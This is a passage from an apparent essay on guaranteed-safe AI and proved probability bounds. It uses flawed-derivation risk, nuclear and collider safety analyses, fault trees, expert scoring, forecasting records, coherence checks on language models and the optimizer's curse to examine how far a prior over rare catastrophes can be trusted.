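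Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any method of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, which could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

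The general reply is right that testing has assumptions too. The zero-failure test assumes that future openings resemble past ones, but an owner can think about that one assumption, whereas a derivation may depend on dozens. The remark about dangerous AI is less convincing because a plan has to be right only about its own steps, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong.

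### The chance that the derivation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small derived probability deserves suspicion even if its authors have been careful. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that a decision-maker needs is

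P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

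If the valve burst, 50,000 units of utility would be lost, so the break-even probability of a burst is one in a million. If engineers derive a burst probability of one in a billion, the verifier accepts a proof that opening the valve is worthwhile, with a thousandfold margin. Including the flaw raises the probability slightly above break-even, so the valve should stay shut. Halving either of the one in a thousand figures would reverse the decision again, so the choice depends on two rough guesses that are not in the proof.

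The correction matters much less at ordinary stakes. If the derived probability of a burst is 0.001 and the break-even probability is 0.05, the same allowance for a flaw leaves the probability of a burst at 0.001 to three decimal places.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the derived one, but a figure of one in a billion leaves hardly any room below it. They also say that their argument doesn't rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can disprove that dropping it will destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as those that lotteries depend on. And if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one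 in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

An agent's builders could include the possibility of a flaw in the prior by giving probability 0.001 to the hypothesis that the derivation is wrong, and some probability to a burst in that case. The verifier would then reject the proof for the 50,000-unit valve. This is better than leaving the possibility out, but Ord and colleagues note that an argument can include the chance of errors in its parts but can never fully account for the chance that the argument itself is wrong. The builders might also have misjudged what happens if the derivation is wrong.

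### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told a small group working on the atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. There were no past cases to consult. In an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, a leading authority on fusion, recalled that he calculated the reaction and found it "incredibly unlikely". He was completely certain of this by the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945.

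Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, now released by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their method resembles an overapproximation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed a large target area for every collision and used the energy release of the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even so, hot air lost energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, to a factor of less than three at the highest temperatures they considered, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures.

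The pessimistic assumptions protected the conclusion against wrong numbers but not against a process missing from the analysis. The paper acknowledged a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Popular accounts attach a probability of doubtful origin to this calculation. Horgan cites a 1959 magazine interview by Pearl Buck in which Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. According to Nautilus, Compton reportedly required in the same article a chance below three in a million, a threshold nine times as high. Bethe later wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere.

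Even if someone had derived the figure of one in three million, the calculation could have been wrong. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that people should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error in such a calculation, and doubts that the physicists met even this standard. If there had been a 1% chance of a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of ignition given a flaw, the probability of ignition would have been about one in 100,000, or about thirty times the derived figure. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the physicists had a strong reason to want the answer they got. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently while a "red team" looked for the strongest case against going ahead.

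The same group misjudged a related question. In 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, but Bethe recalled that this later proved very difficult. Since air is a far worse fuel than deuterium, correcting the error made the conclusion about the atmosphere more secure.

### The yield of Castle Bravo

The error Ord has in mind concerns Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The yield was 15 megatons, when the bomb's designers had expected about 5. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing to the explosion, but it contributed more energy than lithium-6, the intended fuel. Ord and colleagues consider this a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but left out a reaction. The designers had spent longer on this calculation than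 the 1942 group spent on the atmosphere.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the official history, reports that the test's scientific staff had asked the designers for an upper limit on the yield as well as a best estimate. Eleven days before the test, the designers replied that the yield could be as large as 15 megatons. The rule was to use the upper limit when planning how to protect people and the best estimate when planning how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft using a private limit of more than 15 megatons, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have prevented immediate deaths. The actual yield was three times the best estimate but did not exceed the upper limit.

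Fallout nevertheless reached several inhabited atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The unexpected yield made the contamination worse but was not its main cause. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that a bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the atolls. The night before the test, planners estimated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap, and judged that no fallout should get that far. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes radioactive powder falling there about five hours after the explosion. The wind forecast had been accurate to within about ten degrees, but the powder came from the upper part of an enormous cloud.

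Bravo is thus evidence both for and against relying on a proved bound. The deliberately cautious limit on the yield held despite a serious mistake in the physics, as defenders of overapproximation would hope. But the harm came from an error in predicting where the debris would go, and that prediction had no comparable margin.

### The collider reports

Particle colliders raised a similar worry about destroying the Earth, and in this case the safety reports did give very small probabilities. One concern was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. An influential 1999 analysis used this evidence to derive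 a probability of such a disaster below two in a billion per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that derivation. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. The chance of an error in a single step is already 50,000 times the derived probability.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, the only people left to look at the evidence would be on planets that had been lucky so far. They allowed for this with a model of when planets form and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held, though with a smaller number than before.

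The main concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published no probability of disaster in their 2008 analysis, though according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. If the analysis had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, that chance would add more than 10^−40 to the probability of disaster, unless the probability of disaster given a wrong analysis was itself below 10^−36.

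Ord and colleagues have a higher opinion of the written analysis because it gives three arguments for safety, and a mistake in one leaves the others in place. First, several theories imply that any black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, those able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

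Even so, Ord and colleagues judged the analysis insufficient. The Earth had 6.5 billion people, so keeping expected deaths below 1,000 required a probability of disaster below 1.5 × 10^−7. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. This seems to me partly too pessimistic. Even if all three defences failed, the collider would still have to produce black holes, and they would have to grow fast, so the probability given a flaw is surely well below one. But nobody has derived how far below, and the LHC's safe operation since then is little help, because a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly not have led to a disaster by now.

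### Estimating the chance of a flaw

A proof's owner who has to allow for a flawed derivation needs to know how often derivations are flawed. Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions set a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws go unnoticed or lead only to a correction. These figures come from medicine, and the rate in physics may be lower.

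A more specific estimate separates three ways for an argument to fail.

- **Theory.** The background science is inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
- **Model.** The theory is adequate, but its application leaves out something important, as with the lithium in Castle Bravo.
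- **Calculation.** Someone makes a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance that the argument is sound is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are adequate. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where people try hard to get simple arithmetic right but still make dose errors in about 1–2% of administrations. They consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

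A checked proof brings P(C) close to 1 for the steps it covers, but it doesn't change the probabilities for the theory and the model. Suppose the engineers give probability 0.999 to the theory, 0.99 to the model and 0.97 to an unchecked calculation. The chance of a flaw is then about 4%. A perfect checker would reduce it to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the model.

The builders of a prior can also measure how well their reviewers find flaws in a model. Suppose two reviewers work independently, one finding 20 errors and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's errors. If that rate holds for all errors, there are about 30 in total, of which the two have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is probably too low because both reviewers are likely to miss subtle errors. Adding a second derivation from different premises also relies on independence.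 If each derivation has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed only one time in a million, but engineers who trained on the same textbooks may miss the same flaws.

The most direct evidence of a derivation's reliability is a record of earlier derivations by the same methods that were later checked against measurements. As with clean openings, 59 derivations without a serious flaw would support a flaw rate below 5%. An owner with only that record and a break-even probability of one in a million would still need reason to believe that a pipe has less than a one in 50,000 chance of bursting when the derivation is wrong.

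## Testing probabilities of events that have never happened

Suppose the new valve could also rupture the plant's main tank. No plant has ever lost a tank this way, although older valves on similar tanks have opened 10,000 times. A rupture would reduce utility by 50,000 units, so the break-even probability is again one in a million. Even if the owner counts every opening of the older valves as a trial, the upper limit on the probability of a rupture is 0.0003, which is 300 times the break-even probability. The prior gives a rupture a probability of one in 100 million, and the owner wants to know whether to believe it.

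With no ruptures to count, the owner can test only other numbers that the prior implies, or other answers from whoever supplied it.

### Building the probability from parts

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the smaller failures that could cause it. When the accident requires several failures at once, engineers multiply their probabilities. When any one of several failures would be enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is accurate if they are all small.

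The prior's figure for the tank comes from a tree of this kind. The tank ruptures if the pressure surges and all three of its relief valves stay shut. According to the plants' records, one opening in 100 causes a surge, and each relief valve fails one test in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is 0.01 × 0.01³, or 10^−8.

But the three relief valves sit on the same line, and sludge in that line could block them all. Suppose a fraction β of each valve's failures comes from causes that disable all three together. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.01β + (0.01(1 − β))³.

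| Shared fraction of failures (β) | Chance that all three fail | Chance of a rupture per opening | Compared with break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | one hundredth |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | about equal |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 5 times |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 times |

If one failure in twenty is shared, the tree's estimate is too low by a factor of 500. Each relief valve fails one test in 100 in every row, so the records of individual valves fit all four rows equally well. Adding a fourth relief valve on the same line would divide the figure for independent failures by 100 but leave the 5% row almost unchanged.

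The owner can check for shared causes of failure by testing the relief valves together. To show that all three fail together less than one time in 10,000, the plants need about 30,000 joint tests without a triple failure. That is a hundredth of the three million openings that a direct test would take, and a joint test doesn't endanger the tank.

The tsunami that disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup generators was a shared cause of this kind. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes less dramatic ones in the ordinary operation of American reactors. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two cooling trains while the other was out of service for planned maintenance. An operator restored the disabled train four minutes later, and inspectors rated the event of very low safety significance.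 At the South Texas plant in 1993, a backup generator and a steam-driven pump failed while a second generator was down for maintenance. An engineer who multiplied the separate machines' failure rates would miss such overlaps unless the tree had a branch for maintenance.

### Counting near misses

A fault tree also implies how often near misses should occur, and these are more common than accidents. If failures are independent, a surge during which exactly two of the three relief valves fail has a probability of about 3 × 10^−6 per opening. The 10,000 openings of the older valves should therefore have produced about 0.03 such events. If the logs contain two, something is wrong with the tree, because under its assumptions the chance of two or more was only about 1 in 2,300.

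The absence of near misses is less informative. If sludge always blocks all three relief valves or none, surges with exactly two failures will be as rare as the tree implies, even though the real chance of a rupture is 500 times the tree's figure. The warning would be in the maintenance records, which would list valves that failed together when there was no surge. The owner therefore has to decide what counts as a near miss for each way the tree could be wrong.

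The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the best-known programme of this kind since 1979. Its analysts look for precursors, events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if other things had also failed. For each event they calculate a conditional core damage probability, the chance that it would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong. The basic threshold for a precursor is a probability of one in a million. According to Hunter, operators filed 165 reports in 2024, analysts studied 24 of the events closely, and they identified ten precursors. One of the ten came from an inspection and had no operator report.

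Adding up the conditional probabilities gives an expected number of accidents, so a few serious precursors matter more than many minor ones. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The imbalance was greater in earlier decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives counts by severity for 1969 to 2005, when analysts assessed 63,005 events and conditions and found 262 above the threshold. Three had a conditional probability above 1 in 10, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Counting each event at the lower end of its severity band gives 0.36 expected accidents, of which those three events contribute 0.30.

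An estimate of the accident rate from precursors therefore depends mostly on the conditional probabilities that analysts gave to a handful of events. The record shows that these events happened, but analysts need a risk model to estimate how close each one came to an accident, and that model relies on the same independence assumptions that the owner wanted to test. Precursor data can be used to check how often accident sequences begin and how far they get, but someone still has to supply the probability of the last step.

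The programme's results also apply to the whole fleet of American plants. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to estimate the risk from all operating plants over a given period, not from any single plant.

### Scoring the experts

Some branches of a fault tree have no record. For example, nobody has measured how often a full surge would crack this tank, so the people building the prior have to ask experts. They can at least check how good the experts' other answers are.

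The statistician Roger Cooke developed the standard way to test probabilities of events that have never happened, called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a range of values, such as one they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the true value falls outside seven of ten such ranges on the seed questions, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 times.

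That probability is a crude version of what Cooke calls statistical accuracy. The analyst multiplies statistical accuracy by a measure of how informative, or narrow, the expert's distributions are. Experts with low statistical accuracy get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the questions of interest.

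Testing experts is worthwhile because most of them fail. In *expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. The way analysts combine experts' judgments also affects accuracy. Averaging the experts' quantiles (such as their 5% points and medians) is common but produces overconfident distributions, which failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies.

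Weighting by performance did better than equal weighting on the seed questions in all but one of the studies. That comparison is biased in favour of performance weighting, because the same questions were used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored them on the remaining 20%, for every way of splitting the questions. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

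This comparison uses the wrong criterion for a proved bound, though, because a bound needs calibration before information. The winning method had the higher product of statistical accuracy and information because its distributions were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting. Its statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was only about 75% as high. An owner who has to choose between the two might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights and accept wider distributions.

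Seed questions have two further limits. First, each study had between 7 and 17 of them, which is enough to expose an expert whose 90% ranges are far too narrow but too few to test probabilities of one in a million. Second, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, the questions of interest rarely get an answer, which is why experts were asked. Because the held-out questions are also seed questions, we have to assume that an expert who does well on them also does well on the tank.

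### Forecasting records

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets provide many more questions than a panel of experts can answer. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, and found that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reported that the study was published in a journal in October 2026 and that more detailed analyses found systematic errors in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

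A good average can mask such errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on two of the largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trades. For instance, prices for political events tend to be too close to 50%. A user who knows the subject can correct for this, but only because many earlier political questions have resolved, so the same correction isn't possible for a new subject.

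AI systems now have forecasting records comparable with those of the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct contest, held that summer on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily explain that gap, which had been 20 points a year earlier. So for an ordinary event, an AI system can give a builder a probability about as good as a professional forecaster's.

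The questions in these contests are ordinary, however. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples from the same series how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. That season had 297 scored questions. Even if a forecaster had given all 297 events a probability of one in a million and none had happened, the record would support only the claim that their average probability was below 1%.

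Researchers have tried to measure whether forecasting skill carries over to questions about unprecedented events. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about near-term matters such as the price of hydrogen, and about the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long-term risks. The forecasters' record on those questions therefore gives no reason to prefer high or low estimates of the long-term risks.

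The same tournament also shows that forecasts can score well on questions that need little skill. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A source that gives a low probability to everything new will score very well on such questions until one of the events happens.

AI systems first reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% to this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. On three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000. But AI progressing faster than forecasters expected lay behind all four, so the superforecasters' error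 is closer to one mistake than to four, just as several relief valves can fail from a common cause.

A better proxy for the tank would be a forecaster's record on only those events that had never happened when the forecaster gave them a probability. Such a record would be short and its entries would often share causes, but it would test the relevant skill, which is judging how likely unprecedented events are.

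### Checking coherence without outcomes

Each test so far requires an observed outcome, such as a relief valve failure, a surge, or an answer to a seed question. An analyst can test for coherence, meaning whether a source's probabilities fit together, before any of the events occur. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out exactly how much such a check can reveal about calibration.

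Suppose the builders ask a language model two questions about each of many tanks, "Will it rupture?" and "Will it hold?", and it always gives both a probability of 0.8. Exactly one of the two happens for each tank, so the true frequencies add up to 1, but the model's answers add up to 1.6. The errors on the two questions must therefore total at least 0.6, an average of 0.3 per question, whatever happens to the tanks. Kato describes the same bound as a bet. Someone who sells the model a bet on each event at the model's own prices takes in 1.6 and pays out 1, whether the tank ruptures or holds.

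Kato calls a lower bound of this kind a certificate. It shows that calibration is at least this bad, but it doesn't identify the faulty answer, since 0.8 could be right for one question and 0.2 could be right for the other.

When testing a prior about rare events, comparing an event with a broader one that includes it is often more useful than comparing it with its opposite. A ruptured tank is always a damaged tank, so a rupture cannot be more probable than damage. If the average answers are 0.001 for a rupture and 0.0004 for any damage, the two errors must total at least 0.0006, which is 600 times the break-even probability. We can calculate this even though no tank has ever been damaged.

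Incoherent answers on a single occasion don't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Imagine a different system, in which at least one pipe bursts on half of all mornings. Each morning, a model gives the correct probability, 0 or 1, for "Will at least one burst?" but answers 1/2 to "Will they all hold?". Both sets of answers are calibrated, because the pipes all hold on half of the mornings, yet the two answers add up to 1/2 on some mornings and 3/2 on others. If the answers to each question are calibrated, the two probabilities must add up to 1 on average, but not on every morning.

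Kato's main example shows what an analyst can prove between these extremes. The model gives four pairs of answers, each on a quarter of the mornings.

| Kind of morning | "Will one burst?" | "Will they all hold?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The average answer to each question is 1/2, so the averages are coherent and don't show any error. But on mornings of kind 3, the first answer is 0. If that answer is calibrated, no pipe bursts on those mornings, so the pipes always hold and the second answer, 3/4, is too low by 1/4. If some pipes did burst, the second answer's error would shrink, but the first answer's error would grow by at least as much. The two errors therefore total at least 1/4 on mornings of kind 3, and the same reasoning applies to kind 4. These two kinds make up half of all mornings, and we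 average over two questions, so the average calibration error is at least 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

The obvious measure of incoherence is the distance between each morning's answers and the nearest coherent pair, averaged over all mornings. Here that average is 3/16. An auditor who reported it as the calibration error would be claiming three times the error that the answers prove.

Kato tested the method on real systems in a preregistered study. Four models classified texts from two public collections, one of news stories in four categories and one of encyclopedia entries in 14. Kato asked the models for each text's category directly, and also asked separately whether the text belonged to each category and whether it did not. The certificates came from bets that the procedure fixed before receiving each text's answers and settled in the worst possible case. A pilot ruled out one of the eight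 pairs of model and collection. The certificates for the other seven were all positive, from 0.029 to 0.194, and the chance that any of them overstated its model's error was at most 5%.

Kato also compared the certificates with estimates of the calibration error that used the true categories. The certificates were between half and nine tenths of those estimates, so at least half of the estimated error could be detected without any outcomes. The first positive results took between 170 and 1,580 texts. Such a check should work best under the conditions tested here, because each model answered its questions one at a time, with nothing to keep the answers consistent.

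By contrast, a proper prior such as the agent's is by definition a single probability distribution, so all of its answers are coherent and every certificate is zero, even if the prior is as wrong as the forecaster in the desert. A certificate of zero therefore means only "not refuted", as Kato puts it.

The check is therefore useful earlier, when the builders are collecting numbers for the prior from experts or language models, and they should run it before they reconcile the answers. Moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones improves them by some measures, and it never worsens the Brier score (the squared error of a probability), whatever the outcome. But it also brings every certificate to zero. Replacing 0.8 and 0.8 with 0.5 and 0.5, for example, removes the evidence that the source did not understand tanks. Kato also gives an example in which the calibration error goes up.

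### Surviving to look

Records can also mislead if the event would have destroyed whoever kept them. Suppose a tank rupture always burns down the plant and its logbook. An insurer who collects the surviving logbooks will find no ruptures in them, however often tanks rupture. The insurer can avoid this error by listing every plant that ever opened a valve and finding out what happened to each one.

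Nobody can draw up such a list for catastrophes that end humanity. The resulting gap in the record has the name "anthropic shadow", from a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* lists with several later criticisms. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already presented a toy model of the effect. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 planets, and intelligent life survives it, or still appears, on one in ten of those. Observers then exist on 500 untouched planets and 50 damaged ones. Only 9% of the inhabited planets have the catastrophe in their past, so an observer who takes that figure as the risk underestimates it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if the catastrophe has probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*, the factor is

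(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

It grows without limit as *Q* goes to zero. The more lethal the catastrophe, the less the past seems to reveal about it.

One response is to look for evidence that survival does not filter. Tegmark and Bostrom did this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the paper behind their correction to the collider argument. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

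Other philosophers deny that risk estimates based on the past need correcting. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the analogy with survivorship bias, and *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, also argues against adjusting estimates for the effect. The dispute affects how far humanity's survival should lower estimates of risk. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable at first. On one, a catastrophe that kills everyone had a 10% chance of happening by now, and on the other, a 90% chance. Survival is nine times as probable on the first hypothesis, so if it counts as ordinary evidence, the odds become nine to one in favour of the lower risk. If observers must take their own existence as given, the odds stay even.

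The insurer's case doesn't settle this. The insurer would have received some logbooks at almost any rate of rupture, so receiving one is weak evidence about that rate. A high enough risk of catastrophe, by contrast, would probably have left nobody on Earth to ask the question. This difference favours the critics, but a defender can answer that in a large universe somebody was always going to be asking. A longer record of past catastrophes would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what counts as evidence.

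The dispute over the correction hardly matters for the new valve, because nobody had opened one before, so humanity's survival up to that day is not a record of trials. The dispute becomes important only when someone argues that the same kind of event has already happened in nature, as physicists did when they compared the collider's collisions to those of cosmic rays.

### What the tests can establish together

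The owner can combine the tests because they check different numbers in the same fault tree. Joint tests of the relief valves check for shared causes, and near misses check how the failures combine. Seed questions check the experts who supplied numbers for the branches without records. A coherence check can compare the experts' direct estimate with the tree's. If the experts put the probability of a rupture at one in 100,000 and the tree gives one in 100 million, at least one estimate is wrong by more than the break-even probability. The builders can look for the error before anyone opens the valve.

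The coherence check costs the least and should come first, before anyone revises the experts' answers. Most of the money should go to joint tests, because a shared fraction of 1% is enough to reverse the decision about the valve, and no expert is likely to know that fraction to within a factor of ten.

Passing all four tests is weaker evidence than passing four independent ones, because the four rely on the same list of ways a tank can rupture. Suppose the new valve makes the pipes vibrate at a frequency that slowly cracks the tank's main weld, and nobody has thought of this. The relief valves would still pass their joint tests, surges and near misses would still occur as often as the tree implies, and the experts would still answer their seed questions well and give coherent probabilities.

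A long record can put an upper limit on how often a list of failure mechanisms proves incomplete. Hunter reports that the American precursor programme found no new failure mechanisms in the decade to 2024. If each of its 74 precursors was an independent opportunity to find one, unlisted mechanisms account for less than 4% of precursors, with 95% confidence. But this limit applies to reactors that engineers have studied for half a century, not to a newly designed valve that has had no such scrutiny.

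Suppose the builders think there is one chance in 100 that an unlisted mechanism exists, and that it would rupture the tank once in 10,000 openings. The tests would have gone equally well with or without it, so passing them leaves its probability at one in 100. This possibility therefore adds one in a million to the chance of a rupture at each opening, which equals the break-even probability.

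## How choosing among many proposals makes a calibrated prior overconfident

So far the owner has tested a valve that someone picked before knowing its proved value. A suggester may instead consider thousands of actions and submit the one with the highest proved value. A prior that is right on average about all of those actions can be badly wrong about the one submitted, even if the suggester isn't trying to exploit the prior's errors.

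### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. In the simplest one, an analyst compares three options that are all truly worth 0. The estimate of each option has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is correct on average. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

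The disappointment grows with the number of options. The figures for up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's, and the last two come from the same calculation.

| Options compared | Average disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The curse does not depend on normal errors or on equally good options. Ben-Haim gives a short proof for any unbiased estimates. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. Then

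est(*c*) − true(*c*) ≥ est(*c*) − true(*b*) ≥ est(*b*) − true(*b*)

The first step holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *c*, and the second because *c* has at least as high an estimate as *b*. Which option is *b* doesn't depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

Smith and Winkler also calculated the disappointment when the three options differ in value, but a mistake in their simulation made those figures too low. They published corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The figure of 0.85 for equal options was right.

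| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.21 on average. An agent can therefore choose well even when its proved value is too high.

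Choosing among three equally worthless options does harm only if the agent gives up a good fallback. Suppose the fallback is certain to be worth 0.5. With one option, the estimate exceeds 0.5 about 31% of the time, and the agent then wrongly gives up the fallback. With three options, at least one estimate exceeds 0.5 about 67% of the time.

The curse is weaker when all the options share the same errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the average overstatement is zero. At the plant, a mistake about the strength of steel might raise the proved value of every valve equally, so the search couldn't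 favor valves with larger errors. But every proved value would still be too high, and every valve would look too good compared with a fallback that doesn't depend on steel.

### Why a correct prior is immune

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as evidence. The analyst starts with a prior over the options' true values, updates it on all the estimates, and picks the option with the highest expected value after the update. If the prior is correct, this expected value is right on average, even for the chosen option.

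To prove this, let *o* be all the evidence and V(*a*) the expected utility of action *a* given *o*. The prior is correct if V(*a*) is the real average utility of *a* over all cases with evidence *o*. A selection rule *s* takes the evidence and returns an action, *s*(*o*). Then

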